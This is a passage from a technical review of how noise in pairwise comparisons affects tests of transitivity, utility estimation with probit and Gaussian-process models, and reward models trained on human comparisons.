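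For example, suppose e is 0.2 for all three questions. If her true ranking is a, b, c, she states the cycle a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and both times with probability 0.016. If the cycle is her true preference, she states it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and both times with probability 0.262. She is therefore 16 times as likely to state the cycle both times when it is real as when her true ranking is a, b, c.

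The model assumes that errors are independent within a block and that true preferences do not change during it. It also drops the link between error rates and utility gaps, so it can't estimate utilities as the Gaussian model does. But Birnbaum's design seems better for deciding whether a person's cycles are real than one that keeps only frequencies. It can detect when someone switches between opposite cycles, which no test of the frequencies can do.

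Tversky's mechanism is plausible, and a few people may well choose that way reliably, but the evidence that many do is much weaker. Wasson and colleagues, summarising this literature, write that studies with appropriate probabilistic models have found that transitivity holds in human choice, in animals and, recently, in human moral judgment.

### Cycle rates in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked the same question about AI systems in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, usually running each prompt ten times, and fitted a Gaussian utility model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance. They then sampled triples of outcomes and calculated the probability of a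 cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent for the largest.

Random choice would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, so the large models were clearly not guessing. Their low average cycle rate also means that few triples can be reliably cyclic. If each of the three preferences in a cycle has probability 0.9, the triple forms a cycle with probability 0.73, so at most about one triple in 70 could be of this kind.

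The trend is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues read it as growing coherence, but they also found that larger models chose more decisively. A fixed set of utilities with shrinking noise would produce both results. In the running example, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the cycle rate from 9.8 to 0.8 per cent without changing the utilities. The smaller models may therefore have had consistent underlying preferences and more noise. The choice of outcomes matters too, since a list that includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of ten dollars contains many pairs that are easy to decide.

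Later work with a similar procedure also found that one ranking predicts most choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to the choices of seven language models in four domains predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. This is good evidence about the direction of preferences, but it provides little evidence about the strong or moderate forms, which concern how often the better option is chosen.

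In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of other models' answers to the same instructions. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. They showed each pair in both orders and called the judge twice for each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for between 4.0 and 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models had written the answers. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9 to 22.9 per cent.

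These precautions remove most of the randomness from sampling, but Xu and colleagues did not compare their rates with what a noisy but consistent judge would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates are close to 25 per cent, the rate expected from a judge that cannot tell the answers apart. Xu and colleagues suspected this, and found that the order of the answers affected at least one comparison for more than 96 per cent of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were about equally good, as we would also expect from noise.

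Some cycles remained even among instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo's preferences did not depend on the order. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge's changing criteria, as in rock-paper-scissors. That is possible, but their measure treats a probability of 0.49 in the wrong direction the same as a probability of 0, so some of the cycles may consist of near-ties. They acknowledge this and also use a graded measure, which compares the judge's probabilities with those the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

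They found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all instructions, but they do report a subtler violation. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. They write that transitivity would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also wins 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent. This is a small departure from the Bradley–Terry model, but even strong stochastic transitivity holds, because 72 per cent is larger than both 50 and 68 per cent.

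*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers to questions, raises the same problem. It reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. In the running example, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 can produce all three rates. Without an estimate of each judge's noise, we can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 had less consistent preferences than GPT-4o or just found the answers harder to tell apart.

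### Tests that allow for noise

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong form instead of counting cycles. They asked seven language models about all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

For each triple, the researchers measured how far P(x ≻ z) fell below the larger of the other two probabilities. Chance alone produces some shortfall in estimated frequencies, so the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets in which the probability of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. When they analysed each prompt wording and presentation order separately, the typical excess ranged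 from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

This comparison is much better evidence than a cycle rate because it allows for noise, but only noise with the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong form, but the three flats show that this is false when variances differ. They name Mazeika and colleagues' model as an example of the approach they reject, but that model has a separate variance for each outcome and guarantees only the moderate form, so the test does not refute it.

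One of their own examples looks very much like unequal variance, as with the flat with the blurred photograph. DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of Denver's size seemed uncertain. The city ranked third out of 50 in some of the orderings they fitted and 41st in the main one. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8 per cent broke the strong form, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent.

Chawla and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which a model draws one of several rankings for each answer. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley–Terry utilities and tested the fit on held-out pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas. They concede that their data can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise. A comparison with a Gaussian model with unequal variances, the simplest alternative that can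 violate the strong form, would also have been useful.

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling noise by reading choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. They could do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol before it produces one. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as loyalty and physical care, which form 21 pairs. Each model produced a set of 21 probabilities for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

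| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 |
| One ranking, followed with probability at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets satisfying the weak form. The Gaussian model cannot produce the 24 sets that failed it, whatever variances or correlations we choose. Chawla and colleagues' explanation, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, could not fit the 47 sets that failed the test in the last row, because any such mixture is also a mixture of rankings.

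Bias towards one position could explain some of the failures. Suppose that options A, B and C have utilities 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and that we always show the option with the lower utility first. If being first adds 0.5, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The choices form a cycle even though the underlying utilities don't, and the cycle recurs every time if the order stays fixed. Position clearly mattered in the experiment, since reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases.

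Averaging the probabilities from both orders would cancel a constant bias of this kind. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all six severity levels at once. Four of the five models then satisfied both the weak form and the test for a mixture of rankings. They call this an artefact, because for three of these models the average ranking matched none of the individual sets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on average after failing it in all 12 sets. Averaging can hide inconsistency, as in the example of opposite cycles, but part of the improvement may be a legitimate correction for position. Averaging the two orders within each severity level would show how much.

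The same concern applies to Chawla and colleagues' separate analyses of each presentation order. Their pooled analysis balances the two orders but mixes four prompt wordings, so neither approach rules out both explanations.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses a different check based on dollar amounts. If one stable utility measured in dollars determines a model's judgments, the difference between its valuations of two items should match the compensation it gives when asked about them directly. The comparison uses average judgments, so zero-mean noise should largely cancel. A mismatch would be evidence against a stable dollar value for each item, but the model could still have a consistent ranking, which is a much weaker requirement.

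### Models that allow intransitive preferences

If some of the inconsistency is real, a utility function cannot represent it, and we need a more flexible model. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) made this case before most of the work on language models, challenging Chu and Ghahramani's assumption that a single utility function can rank all the items.

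Their alternative replaces the difference u(x) − u(y) with a function g(x, y) of both options, and the probability of x ≻ y depends on g(x, y). The only restriction is that swapping the options reverses the sign, so g(y, x) = −g(x, y). As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, this guarantees asymmetry but not transitivity. For the person who picks whichever flat wins on two of three criteria, g(a, b), g(b, c) and g(c, a) can all be positive. Three utility differences around a cycle cannot all be positive, because they always sum to zero.

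This freedom makes g harder to estimate. With seven options, a utility function has six independent differences, while g can take 21 unrelated values, one for each pair. A Gaussian process reduces the problem by assuming that similar pairs have similar values of g, but Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that models of this general type need a lot of data to learn transitivity where it exists. With few answers per pair, noise can produce a cycle that such a model fits as a real one.

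Chau and colleagues report competitive results on simulated and real data, and say that their findings support the conjecture that preferences in real data often cannot be ranked. Better prediction of new answers suggests that a model with one utility and equal noise is too simple. But unequal variances, position bias and pooled answers from people with different rankings could each give their more flexible model an advantage, even if every person's preferences are transitive.

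## Estimating a utility function from noisy comparisons

So far we have predicted answers from known utilities. A researcher has the answers and must estimate the utilities. The usual tool is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under a given utility function u. A function fits the answers better if it makes them more probable.

### Learning from answers without noise

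If a person never makes an error, she states x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The likelihood of u is then 1 if u matches all of her answers and 0 otherwise. Three options a, b and c have six possible strict orders. The answer a ≻ b leaves three of them, and b ≻ c then leaves only the order a, b, c.

A Bayesian learner also needs a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that describes our beliefs before we see any answers. Each answer rules out the utility functions inconsistent with it, and Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

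Now suppose she also states b ≻ a. No function satisfies both u(a) > u(b) and u(b) > u(a), so the likelihood is zero everywhere and the posterior cannot be normalized. A cycle has the same effect, and a single mistaken answer among a thousand can cause either problem.

Allowing ties does not avoid this. The noise-free likelihood in Chu and Ghahramani allows them, because it only requires the preferred option's utility to be at least as high as the other's. Functions with u(a) = u(b) therefore fit a contradictory pair of comparisons. But Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that a Gaussian prior gives exact equality a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule still divides by zero.

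Errors that don't make the answers inconsistent are harder to notice but also harmful. In the simulated temperature data with two wrong answers and no cycle, the noise-free model would still produce a posterior, but it would assign zero probability to the woman's true utilities.

### The probit likelihood

The probit likelihood replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with the smooth curve Φ. Each answer x ≻ y contributes the factor

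Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) ),

and the likelihood of u is the product of these factors, which is correct for fresh draws. Since every factor is positive, no set of answers has a likelihood of zero. The contradictory pair a ≻ b and b ≻ a has the likelihood p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a ≻ b. This is highest at p = 1/2, so a contradiction is now evidence that the two utilities are close.

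Suppose she chooses a over b in 76 of 100 comparisons. The likelihood is p⁷⁶(1 − p)²⁴, which is highest at p = 0.76. Inverting the choice probability gives the estimated gap:

√2 σ × Φ⁻¹(0.76) = 1.414 × 0.706 σ = 1.00 σ.

The standard error of the proportion is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100) = 0.043. Dividing this by the slope of the choice probability curve at this point, 0.22 per σ of utility, gives a standard error of about 0.19σ for the estimated utility gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from roughly 0.6σ to 1.4σ.

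Larger gaps are harder to measure, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1.

| True gap | Expected wins in 100 | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.18σ |
| 1σ | 76 | 0.19σ |
| 2σ | 92 | 0.26σ |
| 3σ | 98 | 0.43σ |

If a wins all 100 comparisons, the likelihood is p¹⁰⁰, which keeps rising as the gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. The data still give a lower limit of 2.7σ, because any smaller gap would produce a perfect record less than 5 per cent of the time, but they give no upper limit. The problem is common in small data sets. With five comparisons, an option that is one σ better wins all of them about a quarter of the time.

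A prior makes the estimate finite. Suppose our prior for the gap is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2σ. After 100 wins in 100, the most probable gap is 3.7σ. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises this estimate to 4.3σ. After 76 wins in 100, the first prior gives 0.99σ, almost the same as the estimate without a prior. The prior therefore largely determines the size of the estimated gap when a person's answers are perfectly consistent, but hardly affects it when they are mixed.

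Comparisons with other options help too. In the running example, 100 comparisons of a with c measure their gap of 2σ with a standard error of 0.26σ. If we also have 100 comparisons of a with b and 100 of b with c, adding the two smaller estimated gaps gives a second estimate of the gap between a and c. Combining both estimates cuts the standard error to 0.19σ. We can combine them only because the model assumes that the same utility function applies to all three pairs.

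### What the answers can identify

Noise-free answers identify only the order of the options, meaning that even unlimited answers would determine nothing more about their utilities. The order is not always enough to tell which action is better on average. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that yields r or −10 with equal chances. As long as r is positive, someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether r is 5 or 50. But the risky action has the higher average reward only if r is more than 10.

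Noise can supply the missing information. Suppose the rewards are her utilities and σ is 10. If r is 5, she prefers the win to the safe outcome 64 per cent of the time, and the safe outcome to the loss 76 per cent of the time. From these frequencies we can infer that the utility gap between the win and the safe outcome is smaller than the gap between the safe outcome and the loss, so r is below 10 and the risky action is not worth taking. If she never made mistakes, we could not have learned this from her comparisons of outcomes.

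The inference relies on the strong assumption that the same utility governs both a person's errors and her attitude to risk. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment showed that how reliably a person tells two options apart depends on more than how much she cares about the difference.

Even when we know the shape of the noise, we can measure utility only in units of σ. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that σ is not identifiable, because rescaling the utility function can offset any change in it. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, set the noise variance on each option to 1/2 "without loss of generality", which makes √2 σ equal to 1. Chu and Ghahramani instead give each utility a prior variance of 1 and estimate σ. A small σ in one paper can therefore mean the same as a large spread of utilities in another.

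Choice frequencies depend only on the ratio of the utility gap to σ, which also limits comparisons between people. Someone with a utility gap of 1 and σ = 1 chooses a over b exactly as often as someone with a gap of 10 and σ = 10. If we give both people the same σ, an erratic person looks as if she cares little about anything. Adding up the estimated utilities across people would then give her less weight, even if her preferences are as strong as everyone else's.

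The zero point is arbitrary as well. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fixes it by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, but one such rule is enough only if chains of comparisons connect all the options. If a person compares flats in Paris only with each other and flats in Rome only with each other, we can add the same number to the utilities of all the Rome flats without changing the likelihood. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a data set that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

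If errors can be correlated, the comparisons no longer determine even the utility gaps in units of σ. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, show how to turn one solution into others that fit equally well. Suppose a model with uncorrelated errors fits the data. If we give the errors of every two options a correlation of 1/2, shrink all the utility gaps to 71 per cent of their size and halve the variance of any pair-specific errors, every pattern of answers keeps the same probability. The errors now share a common part, like the mood of Thurstone's generous judge, which cancels in every comparison. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández suggest using theory about the subject matter to choose between such solutions.

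Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the utilities are for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. The arbitrary zero and unit do no harm when we pick the best of several flats, because we need only their order, but choosing between a guaranteed flat and a lottery over two others also requires the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

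### How far the estimates rest on the Gaussian shape

We can still learn something about utility gaps without knowing the shape of the noise. Suppose we assume only that the choice probability increases with the gap, following the same curve for every pair. In the running example, a beats b as often as b beats c, so the two gaps are equal and b lies halfway between a and c. The conclusion about r above also requires only this assumption.

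But we can't convert a win probability into a utility gap without knowing the shape of the noise distribution. The table compares the utility gap that gives 99 wins in 100 with the gap that gives 76 wins in 100, for three kinds of noise.

| Noise | Ratio of the larger gap to the smaller |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.3 |
| Gumbel (logistic curve) | 4.0 |
| Cauchy (a bell curve with very heavy tails) | 30 |

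Cauchy noise is an extreme case, but occasional inattention has a similar effect. If a person hits the wrong button once in a hundred answers, she will choose the better option over a far worse one about 99 times in 100, however large the true utility gap is, and the Gaussian model will estimate that gap at about 3.3σ.

In principle, we can infer the shape of the noise curve from the data, because the utility gap between two options equals the sum of the gaps between neighbouring options along the way. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.760 each, Gaussian noise implies that a beats c with probability 0.921, while a logistic curve implies 0.910. Telling these apart takes about 2,000 comparisons of a with c, even if we know the other two probabilities exactly, so most data sets are too small to choose between the curves on this basis. Large gaps are safer to estimate from a chain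 of closely spaced options than from direct comparisons, because the curves differ most in the tails.

Some recent methods estimate the shape of the noise distribution or avoid specifying it. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which is about training language models on preferences, treats the distribution as completely unknown. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests a learner that assumes only that the noise is a mixture of three Gaussians. A single Gaussian gives the probit curve exactly, and a mixture with enough components can approximate any continuous noise distribution.

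In simulations, *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) compares a method that leaves the noise shape open with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes logistic noise. The Bradley–Terry estimates usually had less bias when the noise was logistic, but the flexible method did better when it was not. Even with the wrong noise shape, however, the Bradley–Terry estimates of how measured features affect utility remained unbiased. Assuming the wrong shape may therefore matter less to a researcher who only wants to know whether people prefer larger flats than to one who needs the utility of each flat.

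The arguments for Gaussian noise in this literature are mostly computational. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a system for choosing among language models, uses the probit likelihood because it follows from Gaussian utilities and combines well with a Gaussian-process prior. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that a logistic curve would leave them without an exact formula for the posterior. These are good reasons to use Gaussian noise by default, but they aren't evidence about how people make errors. Chu and Ghahramani say in a footnote that any noise distribution could replace the Gaussian.

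### The Gaussian-process prior

With many options and few answers, the likelihood says little about most of them. A Gaussian-process prior helps by assuming that similar options have similar utilities. For any finite list of options, it treats the utilities as jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and a function called the kernel sets their correlations. Chu and Ghahramani use

K(x, x′) = exp( −(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′ ),

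where the distance is between the options' measured features and a larger κ makes the correlation fade faster.

For room temperatures, Benavoli and Azzimonti use a kernel of this form that gives utilities one degree apart a correlation of 0.80 and utilities three degrees apart a correlation of 0.14. Suppose a person says that she prefers 19 °C to 24 °C. With σ = 1, the probability that she would give the same answer if asked again rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Because the utilities of 19 °C and 20 °C are highly correlated, the probability that she would say she prefers 20 °C to 24 °C rises almost as much, from 0.50 to 0.65.

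If she could report her utility numerically with Gaussian error, the posterior under this prior would be another Gaussian process. But a comparison gives only the sign of a difference, and *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains that the posterior stops being a Gaussian process after a single answer.

### Chu and Ghahramani's method

Chu and Ghahramani get round this with an approximation. Their method has four steps:

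1. Find the most probable utilities. This means minimising

   S(u) = −(sum of ln Φ over the answers) + ½ uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u,

   where u is the list of utilities and Σ is the matrix of their prior covariances. The first term penalises utilities that make the answers improbable, and the second penalises utilities that are improbable under the prior. S is convex, so a numerical search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.
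2. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on this solution, with the same curvature at the peak. This is the Laplace approximation.
3. Choose σ and κ. For each pair of values, the approximation gives the probability of all the answers averaged over the prior, known as the evidence. The method searches for the values with the highest evidence.
4. Predict new answers. The probability that she will prefer x to y is Φ of the difference between their estimated utilities, divided by √(2σ² + the posterior variance of u(x) − u(y)).

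The last formula accounts for the fact that she makes errors and that we don't know her utilities exactly. More data reduces only the second source of uncertainty, so if two options have equal true utilities, the predicted probability that she chooses either one stays near 0.5 however much we learn.

Suppose there are two unrelated options and one answer, a ≻ b, with σ = 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each utility. The function S is smallest when u(a) = 0.36 and u(b) = −0.36, a gap of 0.72. The curvature of S at this point gives the gap a posterior variance of 1.32, compared with 2 before the answer. The predicted probability that she will prefer a again is therefore Φ(0.72 / √(2 + 1.32)) = 0.65.

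The exact probability is 2/3, so the approximation slightly underestimates it. The approximation also misses the asymmetry of the true posterior, which has a longer tail towards large gaps and an average gap of 0.80. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which generalizes the Gaussian process to allow for this asymmetry, and they sample from it instead of approximating it. The Laplace approximation is still used, however. *LILO* (2025), for example, uses a language model to turn a person's written feedback into pairwise preferences and then fits Chu and Ghahramani's model to them.

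Chu and Ghahramani tested their method on five data sets from other prediction problems, including house prices and the ages of abalone. They trained it on between 100 and 1,000 pairs and tested it on 20,000 others. It predicted between 82 and 88 per cent of the test preferences correctly, and was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on three of the five sets.

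These tests show that the method predicts well, but they provide little evidence about how it handles contradictory answers. Chu and Ghahramani generated each preference by comparing two recorded numbers, such as the prices of two houses. Because each item had one fixed number, the preferences could not contain a contradiction or a cycle. Any error in a recorded number was drawn once and reused in every comparison, whereas the likelihood assumes a new draw each time.

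### Three models of the same answers

Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial combines the same prior with different likelihoods, so the effect of each assumption about noise is easy to see. Three of its models are most relevant here.

| | Model 1: consistent preferences | Model 3: probit | Model 4: Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | none | new for each answer | one per option |
| Likelihood | 1 if u fits every answer, otherwise 0 | product of Φ terms | 1 if u + v fits every answer, otherwise 0 |
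| After a contradiction or cycle | no posterior | posterior exists | no posterior |
| After the same answer to a repeated question | no change | larger estimated gap | no change |

Model 3 turns into Model 1 as σ approaches zero, and the same thing happens with more complicated choices. In an example by Benavoli and colleagues, a person rejects one of two options she should have kept, since no available option beats it on both of her criteria. With σ = 1, her two choices have a joint probability of 0.057, which approaches zero as σ does.

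Benavoli and Azzimonti conclude that the probit model is reasonable even for someone whose preferences we know to be consistent. This is true if she makes no errors, but her answers are also perfectly consistent if the noise is drawn only once. Such answers are compatible with a small σ, and a probit model fitted to them tends to treat her lasting errors as part of her utility.

Benavoli and Azzimonti's example 3.12, the simulation with 80 comparisons and one draught error for each of 16 temperatures, illustrates the problem. The errors have a σ of 0.1, which is large given that another of their examples assumes the woman cannot notice a utility difference of 0.025. They fitted both models to the same answers. Model 4, which accounts for the shared errors, recovered the utility function reasonably well. Model 3 fitted the noise, produced the wrong curve and clearly understated its uncertainty.

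The uncertainty was too small because each temperature appears in ten of the 80 comparisons on average, and Model 3 leaves out the error that those comparisons share. In a more extreme case, she would be asked about two equally good options 100 times under a single draw of the noise. She would give the same answer every time, and the probit likelihood would put the utility gap above 2.7σ with 95 per cent confidence.

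Benavoli and Azzimonti's example is limited evidence. It consists of two plots from one simulated data set, without error rates, and they generated the data under Model 4's own assumptions. The direction of the result follows from the mathematics, but we can't tell from one example how large the distortion would be for real people.

Model 4 also depends heavily on its prior. Its likelihood contains u and v only as the sum o = u + v, so the answers alone can't show how much of an option's observed utility is noise. The kernel separates u from v by modelling utility as changing smoothly with temperature and errors at neighbouring temperatures as unrelated. The model can therefore attribute an isolated bump at 17 °C to a draught. For unrelated options, such as films without any measured features, there is no smooth pattern to find, so a lasting error can't be distinguished from a real preference.

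### A likelihood with both kinds of error

Model 4 gives any contradiction or cycle a likelihood of zero, while the probit model ignores lasting errors. We can combine the two by giving each option x a lasting error v(x) with standard deviation σ, and each answer a new error with standard deviation ω. The likelihood is

P(answers | u) = ∫ [ ∏ Φ( (u(x) + v(x) − u(y) − v(y)) / ω ) ] p(v) dv,

where the product runs over all the answers x ≻ y, and p(v) is the Gaussian density of the lasting errors. If each pair appears once, this is the Thurstone–Takane model for a single respondent.

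We multiply the probabilities of all the answers for one set of lasting errors and then average over the possible sets, whereas Chu and Ghahramani average over the errors before multiplying. When σ = 0, the formula becomes the probit likelihood with ω as the noise in the difference, and as ω approaches zero, it becomes Model 4. If ω is positive, every set of answers has a positive likelihood.

The observed utility o = u + v also has a Gaussian-process prior, whose kernel is the kernel of u with σ² added to the variance of each option. We can therefore fit this model by applying the probit model to o and then inferring u from o.

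Repeating questions helps us estimate ω. Suppose two options are equally good and three-quarters of the noise variance in a comparison is lasting. Two answers to the same question then disagree 23 per cent of the time. They would disagree 50 per cent of the time if all the noise were fresh, and never if all of it were lasting. But repeats can't separate u from v, because both stay the same from one answer to the next. We need a smooth kernel or answers from several people with independent errors to separate them.

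A model can have two noise terms and still treat them the same way. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) asks people to compare vibrations and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. It divides the utility gap by √(2λ² + σᵢ²), where λ is a small baseline error on each option and σᵢ is larger for less confident answers. Using confidence this way is a sensible alternative to one fixed σ. But the formula averages over the baseline error separately for each comparison, so it treats both errors as newly drawn each time.

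### What more comparisons buy

The value of repeating a question depends almost entirely on how long the errors last. The table shows how often most of a person's answers favour the worse of two options whose utilities differ by one σ.

| Times we ask | Fresh draws | Single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.093 | 0.240 |
| 9 | 0.041 | 0.240 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.240 |

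If the noise is drawn afresh for each answer, the probability that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of answers. After m answers, this probability is at most (4p(1 − p))^(m/2), where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. For p = 0.760, every two extra answers multiply this bound by 0.73.

The estimated size of the gap improves more slowly. Its standard error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Close options also take many answers to rank. Nine answers bring the chance of a wrong ranking below 5 per cent when the gap is one σ, but a gap of a tenth of σ takes about 850.

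If each option's error is drawn only once, repeating a comparison adds no information. If there are both lasting and fresh errors, repetition averages out the fresh ones and shows which option has the higher observed utility, but that option may still be the worse one. When half of the variance is lasting, the probability of picking the worse option can't fall below 0.159, however often we ask. When three-quarters is lasting, the limit is 0.207, which is barely better than asking once.

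When an error persists across repeated questions, it is better to change its cause than to ask again. If an annotator has misread the description of a flat, nine annotators who each answer once are much more useful than one who answers nine times. If the error comes from a flattering photograph that every annotator saw, we need a different photograph. If utility varies smoothly across options, we can also ask about a similar option, since the answer will have a new error but still be informative about the original option.

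The same issue affects methods that choose their own questions. Houlsby and colleagues ask about the pair whose answer should tell them most about the utility function. They look for pairs where the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible utility function gives a confident prediction. If we already know that two options are equally good, the answer is a coin toss and gives no information about the utility function. If option a is equally likely to be a clear favourite, with a choice probability of 0.95, or a clear loser, with 0.05, the answer is just as hard to predict but gives 0.71 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer.

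This calculation assumes that the noise is drawn anew for each comparison. If the errors stay the same when a question is repeated, the calculation overstates how informative a repeat is, and a method that allows repeats may keep selecting the same pair. Each repeat would give the same answer and increase the estimated confidence in a result that may come from a single error.

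## Consequences for reward models trained on human comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. To train one for a language model, developers usually sample two responses to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and fit the scores so that preferred responses tend to score higher. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is an estimated utility, so mistaken assumptions about noise in the comparisons can change what the language model learns to do.

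### The Bradley–Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the canonical basis for a reward model. If r(x) is the reward of response x, then

P(x ≻ y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x) − r(y).

The second form is the logistic curve. It follows from the additive noise model if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). If the error on x is t, then x wins when the error on y is below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))). Averaging over t, with the substitution s = e^(−t), gives

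∫₀^∞ e^(−s(1 + e^(−Δ))) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) say in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the logistic curve is preferred to the Gaussian one because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, citing work on rating players in games. It is also convenient for reward models, because the negative log-likelihood is the loss that neural-network software already uses for classification. But it may not fit annotators' choices better, since their errors need not follow the same pattern as chess players' losses.

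Reward-modelling data also contain far fewer comparisons per item than tournament data. Sun, Shen and Ton describe a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling data set, each response appears in just one comparison. The annotations therefore can't contain a contradiction or a cycle, and the likelihood is the same whether the noise on each response is drawn once or afresh for every comparison.

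Each pair of responses is compared only once, so fitting that pair alone would give an infinite gap between the two rewards. The estimates stay finite because the network computes rewards from features of the text, which gives similar responses similar rewards, much as a Gaussian-process kernel would.

### Careless labels

For most pairs, the choice of curve hardly matters, because Φ(Δ/(√2 σ)) stays within about 0.01 of the logistic function of 1.2Δ/σ. In the running example, the logistic curve gives P(a ≻ b) = 0.768 instead of 0.760. But the tails differ, and this matters for a reward model whenever an annotator hits the wrong key on an easy pair. The table shows how much an answer that contradicts the true order lowers the log-likelihood.

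| True gap | Gaussian | Logistic | Logistic, with 10 per cent random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3σ | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 6σ | 11.4 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 10σ | 27.9 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

For large gaps, the Gaussian loss on a careless answer grows roughly with the square of the gap, while the logistic loss grows only in proportion to it. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an answer influences the estimated gap during fitting. At 6σ, the slope is 3.2 per σ for the Gaussian curve and 1.2 for the logistic. Under the Gaussian curve, one careless answer at that distance has about 11 times the influence of a correct answer between options one σ apart, compared with about four times under the logistic curve.

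The last column uses a correction from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over an average answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the choice probability to

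P(x ≻ y) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

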